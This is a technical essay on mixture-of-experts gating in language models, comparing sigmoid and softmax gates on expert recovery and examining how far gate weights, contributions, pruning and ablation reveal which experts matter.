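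The router change rate is the share of chosen experts that differ between one saved copy of the model and the next. It was lower with the normalised sigmoid than with softmax, with and without shared experts. One possible reason is that the normalised sigmoid's derivatives contain an extra factor, $1-\sigma(z)$. This factor is one half when the logit is zero, so the same error signal would move the gate less. However, many optimisers rescale gradients, which could cancel much of this effect.

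For expert utilisation, Nguyen and colleagues used Jain's fairness index. If expert $i$ receives a share $r_i$ of the tokens,

$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all $n$ experts get equal shares and $1/n$ when one expert gets everything. Four experts that receive 80, 60, 40 and 20 tokens score 0.83. In all the models, expert use was most even in the early layers and became less even in later ones. The normalised sigmoid kept it more even, especially in the later layers.

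These are useful measures of stability, but a gate can score well on all three without learning anything. If a fixed rule like DeepSeek-V4's hash routing chose the experts for each word, saturation would be 100% from the start and the change rate would be zero. If the rule also spread the words evenly, fairness would be close to 1. Early settling could equally mean that a gate quickly learned a good division of work or that its choices became fixed before it learned one.

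### What it means to recover an expert

The theoretical work starts from an imagined situation in which the right experts exist. Suppose that a mixture of $k^*$ experts generates the data:

$$Y=\sum_{i=1}^{k^*} g_i(X)\,E(X;\eta_i)+\text{noise}$$

Expert $i$ has parameters $\eta_i$. A researcher sees $n$ pairs of $X$ and $Y$ but not the experts, and fits a mixture of the same general form. Estimating an expert means finding parameters close to its $\eta_i$, so that the fitted expert computes nearly the same function as the true one.

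Predicting $Y$ accurately is easier than recovering the true experts, because different sets of experts can add up to nearly the same output. A model can therefore predict well long before its individual experts resemble the true ones. In this literature, sample efficiency refers to the number of data points needed to bring the error in the experts below a chosen level.

The difficulty comes from spare experts. Nobody knows the true number, so the researcher fits more than enough, and two fitted experts may end up sharing the work of one true expert. Suppose each has half of its weight, and their parameters miss the true value $\eta$ by $\delta$ in opposite directions. Treating $\eta$ as a single number, their combined output is

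$$\tfrac12E(x;\eta+\delta)+\tfrac12E(x;\eta-\delta)\approx E(x;\eta)+\tfrac12\delta^2E''(x;\eta),$$

where $E''$ is the second derivative with respect to $\eta$. The two errors cancel except for a term in $\delta^2$. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the combined output is off by something on the order of 0.01. With $n$ data points, the researcher can determine the output to within roughly $n^{-1/2}$. That limits $\delta^2$ to about $n^{-1/2}$, and so limits $\delta$ only to about $n^{-1/4}$. To halve the error in the experts, the researcher needs 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much if there were no duplicates.

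### Why a sigmoid gate resists duplicates

A softmax gate can split an expert into two exact copies without changing the layer's output. Giving each copy the original logit minus $\log 2$ is enough, because $e^{z-\log 2}+e^{z-\log 2}=e^z$ for every input.

A plain sigmoid gate generally can't do this. The copies would need constants $a$ and $b$ such that

$$\sigma(z-a)+\sigma(z-b)=\sigma(z)$$

for every logit $z$ that the expert receives. As $z$ grows, the left side approaches 2 and the right side approaches 1. The equation can hold for all inputs only if $z$ is the same for all of them, so that the gate ignores the input when weighting that expert.

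Nguyen and colleagues therefore treated two cases in their 2024 paper, *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating*. In the constant-gate case (Regime 1 in the paper), no duplicated expert's gate weight depends on the input. In the input-dependent case (Regime 2), at least one does. *On DeepSeekMoE* calls these the sparse and dense regimes, terms unrelated to sparse and dense routing.

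The experts in the 2024 analysis are small networks that apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of the input. The proven rates for plain sigmoid, and the softmax rates from earlier work, are as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Gate | ReLU or GELU experts | Polynomial experts, including linear ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | $n^{-1/4}$ | as slow as $1/\log n$ |
| Sigmoid, constant-gate case | $n^{-1/4}$ | as slow as $1/\log n$ |
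| Sigmoid, input-dependent case | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |

Many feed-forward networks apply ReLU or GELU to their hidden units. Linear experts are harder to recover because their parameters can be confused with those of the gate. For example, in the gated linear expert $\sigma(wx+c)(ax+b)$, changing $w$ and $b$ together has the same second-order effect on the output as changing $a$ and $c$ together, since both mixed second derivatives are $x\,\sigma'(wx+c)$. When there are duplicate experts, the two changes are barely distinguishable from the data.

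The rates translate into very different sample sizes. If the hidden constants are 1 and logarithmic factors are ignored, the researcher needs approximately:

| Rate | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $n^{-1/12}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| $1/\log n$ | 22,000 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

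The constants in a real problem could change every number in the table, but the growth from the first column to the second would be similar.

The rate $n^{-1/12}$ comes from *On DeepSeekMoE*, in which Nguyen and colleagues analysed a mixture with both shared and routed experts. With a softmax gate, a linear routed expert can converge as slowly as $n^{-1/12}$ when three fitted experts duplicate it, while GELU experts converge at $n^{-1/4}$. With a normalised sigmoid gate, both kinds of routed expert converge at $n^{-1/2}$ if the gate depends on the input, but if the gate is constant, sigmoid has no clear advantage over softmax. Duplicated shared experts converge at $n^{-1/4}$ under either gate, since no gate selects them.

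Nguyen and colleagues also ran simulations in 2024, fitting nine experts to $n$ samples from a mixture of eight, with $n$ between 1,000 and 100,000. They repeated each experiment 20 times. For ReLU experts, the combined error in the gate and expert parameters fell as $n^{-0.51}$ with sigmoid and $n^{-0.24}$ with softmax. For linear experts, it fell as $n^{-0.40}$ with sigmoid and $n^{-0.11}$ with softmax. Every run started close to the true parameters, so the simulations did not test how well either gate finds good experts from a random start.

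The simulations in *On DeepSeekMoE* also agree with its theorems, with measured rates between $n^{-0.45}$ and $n^{-0.55}$ for both softmax and normalised sigmoid gates. Each experiment used its own error measure, designed to shrink at about $n^{-1/2}$ if the theorem was right. Some of these measures square the errors or raise them to higher powers, so the similar rates do not mean that the gates did equally well.

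### The faster rate has a different target

In the input-dependent case, a sigmoid gate learns faster because it can't form exact duplicates. But Nguyen and colleagues show that a model fitted with more experts than the true number then converges to the best-fitting mixture with surplus experts, which in general differs from the mixture that generated the data. The result for the normalised sigmoid has the same limitation.

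So sigmoid's rate of $n^{-1/2}$ describes how quickly the fitted experts approach those of the best larger model, while softmax's $n^{-1/4}$ describes how quickly they approach the true ones. The sample sizes in the table are therefore for different tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also allow the estimator to use fewer experts, so it can find the true mixture, even though they define its target only over larger mixtures. The theorem is easiest to apply when someone trains a fixed number of experts and keeps them all.

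In 2026, Pham and colleagues changed the gate to fix this and extended the analysis from predicting numbers to choosing among classes. They multiply each expert's sigmoid by its own learned positive constant before normalising. Two copies of an expert can then each take half of its constant, so their weights add up to the original weight for every input. This lets the fitted model converge to the true mixture.

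The repair removes sigmoid's speed advantage because it allows exact duplicates again. Estimates of a true expert now converge at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ when several fitted experts approximate it, and $n^{-1/2}$ when only one does. Softmax has the same two rates unless a true expert gives the same class probabilities for every input. In that case, softmax can converge more slowly than any polynomial rate in $n$, while the modified sigmoid keeps its rates. For classification, sigmoid's proven advantage is therefore limited to this case.

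In simulations with two true experts, two classes and three fitted experts, the error fell as $n^{-0.49}$ with the modified sigmoid and $n^{-0.30}$ with softmax. With four fitted experts, the rates were $n^{-0.54}$ and $n^{-0.28}$. These runs also started near the true parameters.

### Learning a temperature

Pham and colleagues also considered a sigmoid gate that learns its temperature $\tau$ along with everything else. With the usual inner-product score, the value inside the sigmoid is

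$$\frac{\langle w,x\rangle+c}{\tau}.$$

Doubling $w$, $c$ and $\tau$ together doesn't change the model's output, so the data can't determine their separate sizes. Pham and colleagues prove that no method can estimate all the parameters at a rate that is a power of $n$. They conclude that estimating the experts as well as the gate may take exponentially many samples. In their simulations, the error fell only as $n^{-0.11}$ with three fitted experts and $n^{-0.15}$ with four.

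Pham and colleagues' conclusion about the experts seems too strong. Their bound applies to a combined error over the gate, the temperature and the experts, and the redundancy lies entirely in the gate and the temperature. Dividing $w$ and $c$ by $\tau$ gives a gate without a temperature that computes exactly the same weights. By their own theorem for that gate, the experts can be recovered at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ or $n^{-1/4}$. The exponential requirement would then apply to anyone interpreting the learned temperature or the length of a gate vector. Fixing the temperature before training avoids this problem.

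Their remedy is to replace the inner product with the Euclidean distance between the input and the expert's gate vector:

$$\frac{\|w-x\|+c}{\tau}$$

Doubling $w$ no longer doubles the distance, so rescaling $w$ can't cancel a change in temperature. The theorem gives this gate the same rates as the gate without a temperature, and in the simulations the error fell as $n^{-0.52}$ and $n^{-0.50}$. Pham and colleagues tested the distance-based gate only on simulated data, so its effect on a language model is unknown.

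### From the theorems to trained models

All three papers assume that the data come from a mixture with the same kind of gate as the model being fitted. The 2024 paper calls this assumption restrictive and likely to fail in practice, and Pham and colleagues leave the general case open. In the 2024 paper's main simulation, sigmoid did better even though the data came from a softmax gate. This is encouraging, but the sigmoid theorem doesn't cover this case.

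Text does not come from a mixture of 256 or 896 experts with some true set of parameters. A language model can still have a set of experts that fits text best, but the theorems do not establish how quickly training would approach that set or whether it is the only one. The theorems also describe the best possible fit to the data, while training adjusts a large network's parameters step by step from a random start and may settle on a different solution.

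How strongly a sigmoid gate resists splitting an expert into duplicates also depends on its logits. At a logit of 3, a single expert has a weight of 0.95, while two copies with their logits each lowered by $\log 2$ have a total weight of 1.82. At a logit of −4, the single expert has a weight of 0.0180 and the two copies have a total of 0.0181. If a trained gate's logits stay very negative, it can therefore split an expert almost as freely as softmax can. The theorems still apply, but the faster rate might appear only with an enormous amount of data.

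The theorems do not explain the training results either. Under the papers' assumptions, the model's prediction error shrinks at about $n^{-1/2}$ with either gate, and only the error in the individual experts shrinks at different rates. In the input-dependent case, the sigmoid model's predictions converge to a slightly wrong target. A drop in perplexity from 9.51 to 9.46 is therefore poor evidence that a model has recovered its experts more accurately, although Nguyen and colleagues present their language experiments as support for the theory.

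### Recovered experts and readable weights

Recovering experts matters for interpretability because duplicates can make gate weights misleading. Suppose a softmax gate gives expert A a weight of 0.6 and expert B 0.4. Another model has two exact copies of A, weighted 0.3 each, and B still has 0.4. The layer's output is identical, but B now appears to be the most important expert. An analyst who counted every weight above 0.5 as important would pick A in the first model and no expert in the second.

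Similar models trained on the same data would be easier to compare if training reliably led to the same experts. A description such as "this expert handles dates" would then reflect a stable feature of how that kind of model fits the data rather than an accident of one run. The theory gives some reason to hope that sigmoid gates make this more likely, because their weights make exact duplicates harder to form. Training several models from different random starts with each gate and comparing their experts would test this directly. The training comparisons above measured only accuracy and routing stability within a run.

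Even perfect recovery would not make the weights faithful. Recovery is how closely a fitted expert matches the expert that generated the data, while faithfulness is how closely an expert's weight matches its effect in the trained model. A badly recovered expert could therefore have a faithful weight. In the made-up example at the start, the expert with the smallest weight would still have the largest effect even if all three experts matched the true ones exactly.

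## Reading gate weights as an account of which experts matter

If every expert in a layer has a moderate weight, an analyst cannot tell from the weights alone which experts the layer relied on. The weights are much more informative when the analyst combines them with the experts' outputs and compares them with the weights on other inputs.

### Weight and contribution

An expert's contribution is the vector it adds to the layer's output, $c_i=g_i(x)E_i(x)$. As in the made-up example at the start, a small weight on a large output can add more than a large weight on a small one. For instance, a weight of 0.3 on an output of length 10 gives a contribution of length 3, while a weight of 0.9 on an output of length 1 gives one of length 0.9.

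The length of a contribution can mislead too, because contributions point in different directions and can cancel:

| Expert | Contribution | Length | Part along the layer's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (4, 1) | 4.12 | 1 |
| B | (−4, 1) | 4.12 | 1 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three experts supplies exactly a third of the output, even though the vectors for A and B are four times as long as C's, because the first entries of A and B cancel. Those large entries would still matter if A or B failed. Without A, for example, the layer would return (−4, 2). The last column is therefore a better measure of each expert's share of the output, while length better indicates how much the output could change if an expert failed.

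### Trading weight for output size

An expert in a language model usually ends with a matrix multiplication, so multiplying that matrix by ten makes the expert's output ten times as large. If the expert's gate weight were also divided by ten, the layer's output would not change.

A ReLU gate allows this trade exactly, because dividing an expert's gate vector by ten divides its weight by ten on every input. A plain sigmoid gate allows it approximately when the logits are very negative. The sigmoid is then close to an exponential, and subtracting log 10 (about 2.3) from the logit divides an exponential by ten. This table shows the effect of lowering the logit by that amount and making the output ten times as long:

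| Original logit | Original weight | New weight | New contribution ÷ old contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 7.01 |

For an expert whose logits stay at −4 or below, a tenfold difference in weight can be almost entirely a matter of convention, like the choice between metres and feet. At higher logits the sigmoid levels off, so subtracting a constant from the logit no longer divides the weight by the same factor on every input.

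With softmax or a normalised sigmoid, lowering one expert's logit also raises all the other experts' weights by a common factor. In Kimi K3, this factor would not change the routed experts' combined output, because the layer rescales their weighted sum to a standard size. Top-k selection limits the trade, since an expert with a lower logit runs less often unless its selection bias compensates.

Scaling conventions can also determine how evenly a gate appears to spread its weights. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar, 2026) combined seven classifiers that recognise emotions from text, voice, faces or combinations of these. The gate was a formula whose only tunable parameter was a temperature. It scored each classifier by how strongly the input features influenced that classifier's prediction, then applied softmax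 to the scores.

Averaging the influence over a classifier's features gave nearly uniform weights. Summing it instead made one classifier dominant on every test example, usually the one that used all three kinds of input and had 2,048 features (the face classifier had 512). The summed version was also more accurate, scoring 0.596 against 0.567. The near-uniform weights were therefore not evidence that the seven classifiers were equally useful.

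### A procedure for reading a layer

Suppose three experts all run on an input alongside a shared expert, and the gate gives the three weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. That is 2.998 effective experts out of a possible 3, so the weights look almost useless as an explanation. To keep the example small, each output has two entries, and the first measures support for the answer the model gave:

| Expert | Output | Weight | Contribution | Effect on the answer | Average weight | Effect of departing from the average |
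| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (4, 0) | 0.35 | (1.40, 0) | 1.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| B | (1, 6) | 0.33 | (0.33, 1.98) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | (−2, 1) | 0.32 | (−0.64, 0.32) | −0.64 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Shared | (3, −1) | none | (3, −1) | 3.00 | none | none |
| Sum | | 1 | (4.09, 1.30) | 4.09 | 1 | 1.20 |

The analyst first computes each expert's contribution, which is its output multiplied by the weight the layer applied, including any final multiplier such as DeepSeek-V4's 1.5. This accounts for differences in output size between experts. The contribution also doesn't depend on how training happened to split it between weight and output size.

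The next step is to project each contribution onto something of interest. To explain the layer's output $y$, the analyst can compute each contribution's share,

$$s_i=\frac{\langle c_i,y\rangle}{\|y\|^2}.$$

The shares add up to 1, but an individual share can be negative or greater than 1. To explain the final answer, the analyst replaces $y$ with $u$, the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the layer's output, and computes $\langle c_i,u\rangle$. In the table, $u$ is (1, 0).

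Projection corrects for cancellation and for contributions unrelated to the answer. B has the longest contribution of the three routed experts (2.01), but nearly all of it lies in the second entry. The gradient is only a local approximation because later layers may not respond in proportion to a large change, especially when the experts are in an early layer.

Subtracting each expert's average weight then separates the gate's response to this input from its usual behaviour:

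$$g_i(x)E_i(x)=\bar g_i\,E_i(x)+\big(g_i(x)-\bar g_i\big)E_i(x)$$

A layer with fixed weights would produce the first term. The second comes from the gate's response to this input. A's weight is 0.20 above its average, which adds 0.80 to the answer's support. C's output counts against the answer, so reducing its weight from the usual 0.52 to 0.32 adds another 0.40. Together, these changes account for 1.20 of the 4.09, which can't be seen from the three nearly equal weights alone.

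This step corrects for experts that get a high weight on every token, but it should not replace the earlier steps, because B still contributes here even though its weight always equals its average. In a sparse layer, the average should cover only the tokens on which the expert ran. Otherwise it mixes how often the gate selects the expert with how much weight the expert gets when selected.

Finally, the analyst has to include the shared expert, which supplies 73% of the support for the answer in this example. Without the shared expert, the total would be 1.09, and A would appear to supply 128% of that total. In Kimi K3, the analyst also has to apply the layer's rescaling and expansion to each routed contribution before comparing it with the shared experts' outputs, which bypass both steps.

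The procedure takes little compute compared with removing experts one at a time. The model already computes the outputs of every expert that runs, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the layers. The analyst also needs a sample of other inputs to calculate the average weights, but has to collect it only once.

### What small changes between inputs can show

A gate can give experts nearly equal weights on every input and still respond to differences between inputs. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.22 and 0.18 on one input, and 0.18 and 0.22 on another. With the experts' outputs held fixed, this shift of 0.04 changes the layer's output by 0.04 times the difference between the two experts' outputs. The change has length 0.4 if that difference has length 10, but only 0.004 if it has length 0.1.

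Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derived the same dependence while studying how to shrink models by merging experts. If $r(x)=g_i/(g_i+g_j)$ is the first expert's share of a pair's weight, replacing the pair with a fixed blend, in which the first expert always has a share $\alpha$, causes an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\|E_i-E_j\|^2\big].$$

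The error can be zero if the share never changes or if the two experts always agree. Variation in the weights therefore matters only as much as the experts differ. In the ordinary reward model, for example, the experts' judgements were fairly similar, which limited the effect of small changes in its almost uniform weights.

Lasby and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the formula. Merging the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B into 64 cut its average coding score from 0.558 to 0.397 or 0.364, depending on the method. Deleting 64 experts, so that the gate can still weight each remaining expert separately, cut the score only to 0.541. This is not a clean test of the formula, because the merging methods averaged the experts' parameters, and the resulting network need not behave like a blend of the originals.

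### Deciding which experts to delete

Companies that want to run a large model on less memory need to know which experts it can do without, so pruning (deleting experts permanently) is a practical test of importance measures. Lasby and colleagues scored each expert by the average length of its contribution over the tokens on which it ran:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\|c_i(x_t)\|$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_{m_i}$ are the tokens in a sample of text on which expert $i$ ran, and $c_i(x_t)$ is its contribution on each. The researchers compared this method, called REAP, with two others. One deletes the experts that the gate selects least often. The other adds up the lengths of an expert's outputs, ignoring its gate weights, and deletes the experts with the lowest totals. They removed half the experts in every layer without any retraining, then measured the models' scores on a pair of programming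 tests:

| Model | Intact | Pruned by frequency | Pruned by total output length | Pruned by REAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.814 | 0.668 | 0.753 | 0.780 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.786 | 0.511 | 0.721 | 0.679 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.841 | 0.007 | 0.777 | 0.822 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.828 | 0.112 | 0.722 | 0.819 |

Frequency was a poor guide to importance, and it failed badly in the two largest models. One reason is that it ranks experts highly when they run often, even if they contribute little. If one expert runs on 1,000 tokens with contributions of length 0.1 and another runs on 10 tokens with contributions of length 3, frequency ranks the first higher, while REAP ranks the second higher. Even summing the contribution lengths would rank the first higher, by 100 to 30.

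The results are less clear about the gate weights themselves, because no method in the table prunes by weight alone. Unlike the total-length method, REAP uses the weights and averages instead of adding, so its advantage could come from either difference. On GLM-4.5-Air, the total-length method did better than REAP in this table, although REAP led on another programming test (0.352 against 0.253). The clearest finding is that output size carries information that selection counts do not.

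REAP uses the lengths of experts' contributions and ignores their directions, so it would give two experts high scores even if their contributions always cancelled. Its scores also depend on the sample of text used to compute them, because an expert's importance depends on the task. When Lasby and colleagues computed the scores from general web pages instead of programming examples, several of the pruned models could no longer write coherent code.

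An expert's score also depends on the rest of the model. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applies REAP one layer at a time, scoring each layer's experts on the outputs of the layers it has already pruned. It does not prune shared experts, so the scores rank only the routed ones.

### Experts that matter through one token

A few experts can matter far more than any average would suggest. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for experts whose outputs contain extremely large values. They found three among the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. The largest output values from these experts were 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 and 19.1 for the next two.

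The researchers then made the model skip these three experts whenever the gate selected them. As a control, they skipped three random experts, averaging the results over five draws:

| Measure | Intact | Without the three super experts | Without three random experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.8 |
| Harder mathematics with long reasoning, % correct | 88.0 | 1.4 | 89.0 |

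Choosing the random experts from the same layers as the super experts made no important difference. On the harder problems, the damaged model repeated itself in nearly every answer until it ran out of space. In DeepSeek-R1, skipping ten of 15,677 experts reduced the average score on five reasoning and coding tests from 75.6% to 1.8%. Perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so a test based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the damage.

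Su and colleagues traced the effect to the first token of a text. Later tokens direct much of their attention to it, even when its meaning is unimportant, and Transformers depend on this pattern. The super experts' huge outputs enter the first token's vector and make it stand out. Removing these experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced the attention from later tokens to the first token by about 90%.

The gate gave these experts exceptionally high scores on the first token, so they are not an example of low weight and high importance. An analyst who looked at that token would have noticed them. But it is only one of the 2,048 tokens in the sample, so it barely affects an expert's average weight. Even on the first token, a softmax weight can't exceed 1, so it can't show that one expert's output is dozens of times as large as another's.

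A large output isn't enough to show that an expert matters either. Su and colleagues also found experts with extreme outputs in the final layers, but these experts did not create the lasting signal in the first token and were less important. This is a reason to project experts' contributions onto the final answer as well as onto the layer's own output.

### Routing share and gradient influence

*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of an expert's importance in a system whose experts are whole language models. A small network, the orchestrator, decides which of ten models to consult and in what order. Routing share is the total probability of passing a problem to an expert from the others. Gradient influence is how strongly the orchestrator's choices respond to small changes in its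 representation of the expert's output.

The researchers ranked the ten experts by each measure after each of five rounds of training. They also blocked the top expert on each ranking and measured how much the routing probabilities changed (using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes):

| Task | Rank correlation between the measures | Change after blocking the most influential expert | Change after blocking the most routed expert |
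| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 0.15 to 0.65 | 2.37 | 1.40 |
| School mathematics | 0.38 to 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| Programming | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that routing share is a poor proxy for importance. The measures don't coincide, but all fifteen correlations were positive. Only one was statistically significant, which is weak evidence against a relationship when there are just ten experts to rank. Gradient influence predicted disruption better than routing share did in mathematics, but worse in programming. The general-knowledge results varied too much to show which predicted it better.

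The study also provides only indirect evidence about gate weights in an ordinary layer. The paper stresses that its gradient measures influence on the orchestrator's choices, not on the quality of the answer. Blocking the most influential expert lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.8 points, but the paper gives no comparable figures for blocking the expert routed to most often.

### The earlier dispute over attention weights

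Researchers had a similar argument about attention in 2019. An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a softmax weight and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the words' vectors. Many papers had presented the highest-weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mainly using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient measure was only 0.37, and it was about 0.3 with a measure that deletes one word at a time.

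Jain and Wallace also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the network gave a high weight to "waste", but moving the attention to "was" produced the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not refute the first. Jain and Wallace had also altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the altered weights. A yes-or-no classifier reduces a review of about 179 words to a single number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result.

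In one of their tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks whose attention weights were always equal and compared their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, with those of ordinary networks. On one set of news articles, the equal-weight network scored 0.960 and the ordinary one 0.964, so the learned weights could explain very little of the network's performance. The gap was larger on hospital records of diabetes, where the scores were 0.706 and 0.775.

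"Attention is not not Explanation" reports another test, in which a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation was given the recurrent network's attention weights. On the diabetes records, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore contained information about the words that the alternative weights lacked. On another medical task, though, the two sets did equally well.

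*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people who want to know which words mattered should use methods designed to measure that, rather than attention weights. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied tasks where the weights did correlate with importance and concluded that showing them to people was still not an effective way to increase trust in a model. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, predicted that the dispute over attention as explanation would not be resolved soon.

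Some of the objections are weaker for gate weights. In a recurrent network, the vector for "waste" also contains information from the surrounding words, so its weight applies to more than that word. Jain and Wallace found much higher correlations, about 0.65 on the movie reviews, in simple networks that process each word separately. Experts are more like these simple networks, because each expert computes its output without access to the others' outputs. But later layers receive only the combined result, so the experts' outputs are mixed there.

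Alternative weights that give the same output are also harder to find for a single layer. Kimi K3 combines the outputs of 16 experts, each a vector of 3,584 numbers. Unless one of those outputs is a linear combination of the others, no other set of weights gives the same sum. Different sums can still lead to the same final prediction, though, and if some experts are near-copies of each other, very different weights can give nearly the same sum.

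The equal-weights test also applies directly to gate weights. The earlier experiment that discarded a trained model's gate weights ran this test without retraining. Wiegreffe and Pinter's version, with retraining, would be a fairer test of whether a model needs unequal weights.

### Is it better to have a weight for every expert?

Dense and sparse gates both give graded weights to the experts they use, so with either kind of routing an analyst can see degrees of involvement, not just which experts ran. But the order of the weights can differ from the order of the experts' contributions, so the gradation is useful mainly after the analyst has taken the experts' outputs into account.

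Dense weights also show near-ties that the cut-off in a sparse layer hides. If four experts have logits of 3, 1, 0.99 and −1, a top-2 layer gives the third expert a weight of zero, although it nearly tied with the second. A dense layer would give those two experts nearly equal weights. However, the zero in the sparse layer is accurate, because the third expert added nothing to the output, and an analyst can still see from the logits how close it came to being selected.

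Expert contributions add up to the whole routed output in both dense and sparse layers, because the experts that a sparse layer leaves out contribute zero. Dense routing also provides every expert's output for the input, which is useful for comparing experts but takes a lot of computation.

The obvious drawback is that the list of contributions can be long. Finedeep, which runs all its experts, has only eight in each group, but a dense layer with 896 experts would produce 896 contributions for every token. An analyst can shorten the list by keeping only the largest contributions that together make up, say, 90% of the total magnitude. This works well if a few contributions dominate. If all 896 had equal magnitude, the shortened list would still have 807 entries, and the layer would have no short explanation in terms of individual experts.

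A long list of experts is even harder to interpret when near-copies split a weight between them. Grouping experts with similar outputs and adding up their contributions solves this, because the group's total is the same however many copies split the weight. However, the analyst has to decide how similar two experts must be to belong together, which adds a cut-off that is not part of the gate.

Small differences between weights may also be accidents of training. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks from different random starts to see how much attention weights vary because of the starting point alone. The same check would work for gates if the analyst first matched up the experts across models. Another check, which takes less compute, is to replace every weight with that expert's average and measure the model's performance again. If performance doesn't fall, the changes in weight from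 one input to the next explain little of the model's performance, however regular they look.

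## Testing the reading by switching experts off

If a layer relies on an expert, switching that expert off should change the model's output. This is easy to test, but the gate affects what the test measures, because some gates redistribute the removed expert's weight among the others.

### What removal changes

Suppose every expert in a layer runs and an analyst removes expert $i$. In a plain sigmoid gate, each remaining weight depends only on its own logit, so it stays the same, and the layer's output $y$ loses exactly expert $i$'s contribution, $g_iE_i$.

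With softmax or a normalised sigmoid, the remaining weights must sum to 1 again, so the gate divides each of them by $1-g_i$. The output becomes

$$y_{\text{rest}}=\frac{1}{1-g_i}\sum_{j\neq i}g_jE_j.$$

The original output was $y=g_iE_i+(1-g_i)\,y_{\text{rest}}$. Subtracting $y_{\text{rest}}$ from both sides gives the change:

$$y-y_{\text{rest}}=g_i\,(E_i-y_{\text{rest}}).$$

The effect of switching an expert off depends on its weight and on how much its output differs from what the other experts would produce without it. If there is no difference, switching it off has no effect, however large its weight.

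Removing the first expert from the four-logit example (3, 1, 0 and −1) has these effects on the weights:

| Gate | Weights before | Remaining weights after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Normalised sigmoid | 0.39, 0.30, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 |
| Plain sigmoid | 0.95, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 |

Removing the first of the four experts multiplies the remaining weights by 5.9 under softmax and by 1.6 under the normalised sigmoid. If all four experts return the same vector $v$, the removal doesn't change the output under either of these gates, even though the first expert had 83% of the softmax weight. Under the plain sigmoid, the output shrinks from $2.45v$ to $1.50v$. A redundant expert can therefore look important under a plain sigmoid gate because removing it lowers the total weight.

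An analyst can also set an expert's output to zero and keep the other weights fixed, which removes $g_iE_i$ even from a softmax layer. *From Observation to Intervention* uses this version of the test. The two versions can give different results for the same expert, as in the made-up example at the start.

### When another expert takes its place

In a top-k layer, removing an expert before selection lets in the expert with the next-highest selection score. Call the newcomer $m$ and its new weight $g'_m$. With a gate that rescales the chosen weights to sum to 1, the change in output is

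$$y-y'=g_i\,(E_i-y_{\text{rest}})-g'_m\,(E_m-y_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $y_{\text{rest}}$ is the reweighted output of the $k-1$ survivors. The second term is the part that the newcomer makes up for. If the newcomer has a similar output and weight, the two terms nearly cancel, and the test finds no effect even if the layer badly needs one of the two experts.

In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) instead split the change into a part from swapping experts and a part from rescaling the remaining experts. They treat the second part as small because pruning usually removes experts with low weights, whose replacements have similar weights. This assumption is less safe when an analyst tests the most heavily weighted expert. In a top-2 version of the example, removing the first expert raises the second expert's softmax weight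 from 0.12 to 0.73 and its normalised sigmoid weight from 0.43 to 0.59.

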